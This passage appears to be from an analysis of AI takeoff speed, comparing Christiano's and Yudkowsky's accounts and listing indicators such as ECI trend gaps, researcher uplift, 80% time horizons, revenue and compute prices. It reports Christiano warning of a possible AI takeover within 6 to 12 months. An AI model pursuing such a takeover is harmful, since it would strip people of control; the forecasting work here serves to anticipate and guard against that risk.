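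The forum post *takes on takeoff* notes that smooth changes in compute, investment or loss can produce jumps in measures that depend on them, such as all-or-nothing test scores. Decisions can also turn gradual improvement into abrupt change. For example, a company might keep all its programmers while AI is slightly worse than they are, then dismiss most of them within a month once it is slightly better.

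World output can hide gradual progress until late, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues, so it would be a poor early warning. Suppose that AI produces 1% of world output and quadruples its production every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 106, 121, 172 and 367 over the next four years. It doubles within a single year before it has doubled over any complete four-year period, which fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though AI has grown at a constant rate. Fourfold growth is plausible, since the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies' revenue was growing 4.1-fold a year in late 2025, though it may not keep growing at that rate.

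So far, events fit Christiano's account better. AI was already speeding up research substantially before it could do the most important parts alone, and METR could measure the effect while people were still in charge. These observations don't test Yudkowsky's main prediction, which concerns what happens near and beyond human level. The two accounts also differ less in practice than they used to. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano said that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon and that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

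### Signs to watch

The four courses look very similar at first, so telling them apart requires evidence about what is causing the level of capability, as well as the level itself. In spring 2026 Todd proposed several indicators, including new releases, researcher uplift, 80% time horizons, revenue and the price of compute.

The most direct sign of a lasting change is that successive releases land further and further above the old ECI trend. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both roughly 6 points above that trend, and whether the gap is growing won't be clear until the next generation of models is released.

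If the gap between internal and public models widened, releases would understate the current speed of progress. The best-documented delay in late 2026 was for Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR had tested almost seven weeks before its release. At the ordinary pace, a seven-week delay leaves public models seven weeks of progress behind internal ones. At the 25-fold speed-up that the scenario reaches in September 2027, the same delay would leave them behind by more than three years of progress at the ordinary pace. Outsiders would therefore need to know what internal models can do as well as how long companies hold them back.

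Researcher uplift helps to distinguish a feedback loop from an unusually large training run, which could raise capability without making anyone more productive. Estimates for 2026 differ widely. Todd reports that Greenblatt estimated about 1.6 in the spring, Kwa's figure for the second quarter was about 2.5, and Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 12 in October. Forecasts depend heavily on the true figure. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding by assuming that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central values were a starting coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Starting from 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic staff, would make that date eight months earlier.

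Companies could supply firmer evidence than opinion polls do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the number of human researchers, how computing power is divided between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. They consider these measures relatively straightforward. If capital's share rose while research output grew faster, that would suggest AI was replacing researchers. But it could also mean that the company was buying more chips for experiments, so analysts would also need to know how it divided its computing power.

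Time horizons at 80% reliability show whether models are becoming dependable enough to work alone. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time but only one-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of every task, the 80% horizon would be almost a third of the 50% horizon, or about four and a half hours. The actual gap is much larger, which suggests that models fail at some fairly short tasks while succeeding at some very long ones. If the 50% horizon jumps and the 80% horizon doesn't, models have probably become better at certain kinds of work without becoming generally reliable.

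For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation from ECI gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, but figures on real work at OpenAI implied about 12 minutes. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one. If a working year is 2,000 hours and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models would meet the one-year requirement in about 22 months from the first figure and in about four years from the second.

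Revenue shows whether customers value the new abilities, and it pays for more computing power. Todd calculated that leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. It was unclear whether Anthropic would keep its faster trend once it had caught up with OpenAI. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) points towards a slowdown. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, but growth over the previous quarter had fallen from 144% to 47%. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the later one by 4.7, which matches the leading companies' growth in 2025. Anthropic's revenue therefore gave no sign of a new acceleration in the autumn. However, a single quarter is weak evidence, and a company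 short of chips can't sell everything its customers want.

The price of computing power reflects how much people gain by running AI on it. It normally falls by about 30% a year as chips improve, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in the four months to spring 2026. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip then cost about $2 an hour. Todd expects that if AI could fully replace remote workers while chips remained scarce, the price could approach a typical US white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. A long rise while the supply of chips kept growing would suggest that software was making each chip more valuable, but a short rise could come from the sudden popularity of coding agents. Anthropic mainly blamed costly short-term computing contracts for its operating loss in the third quarter, which is an indirect sign that computing power was still expensive in the autumn. Such contracts may carry a premium even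 when the general price is falling, so they don't show that the spring's rise had continued.
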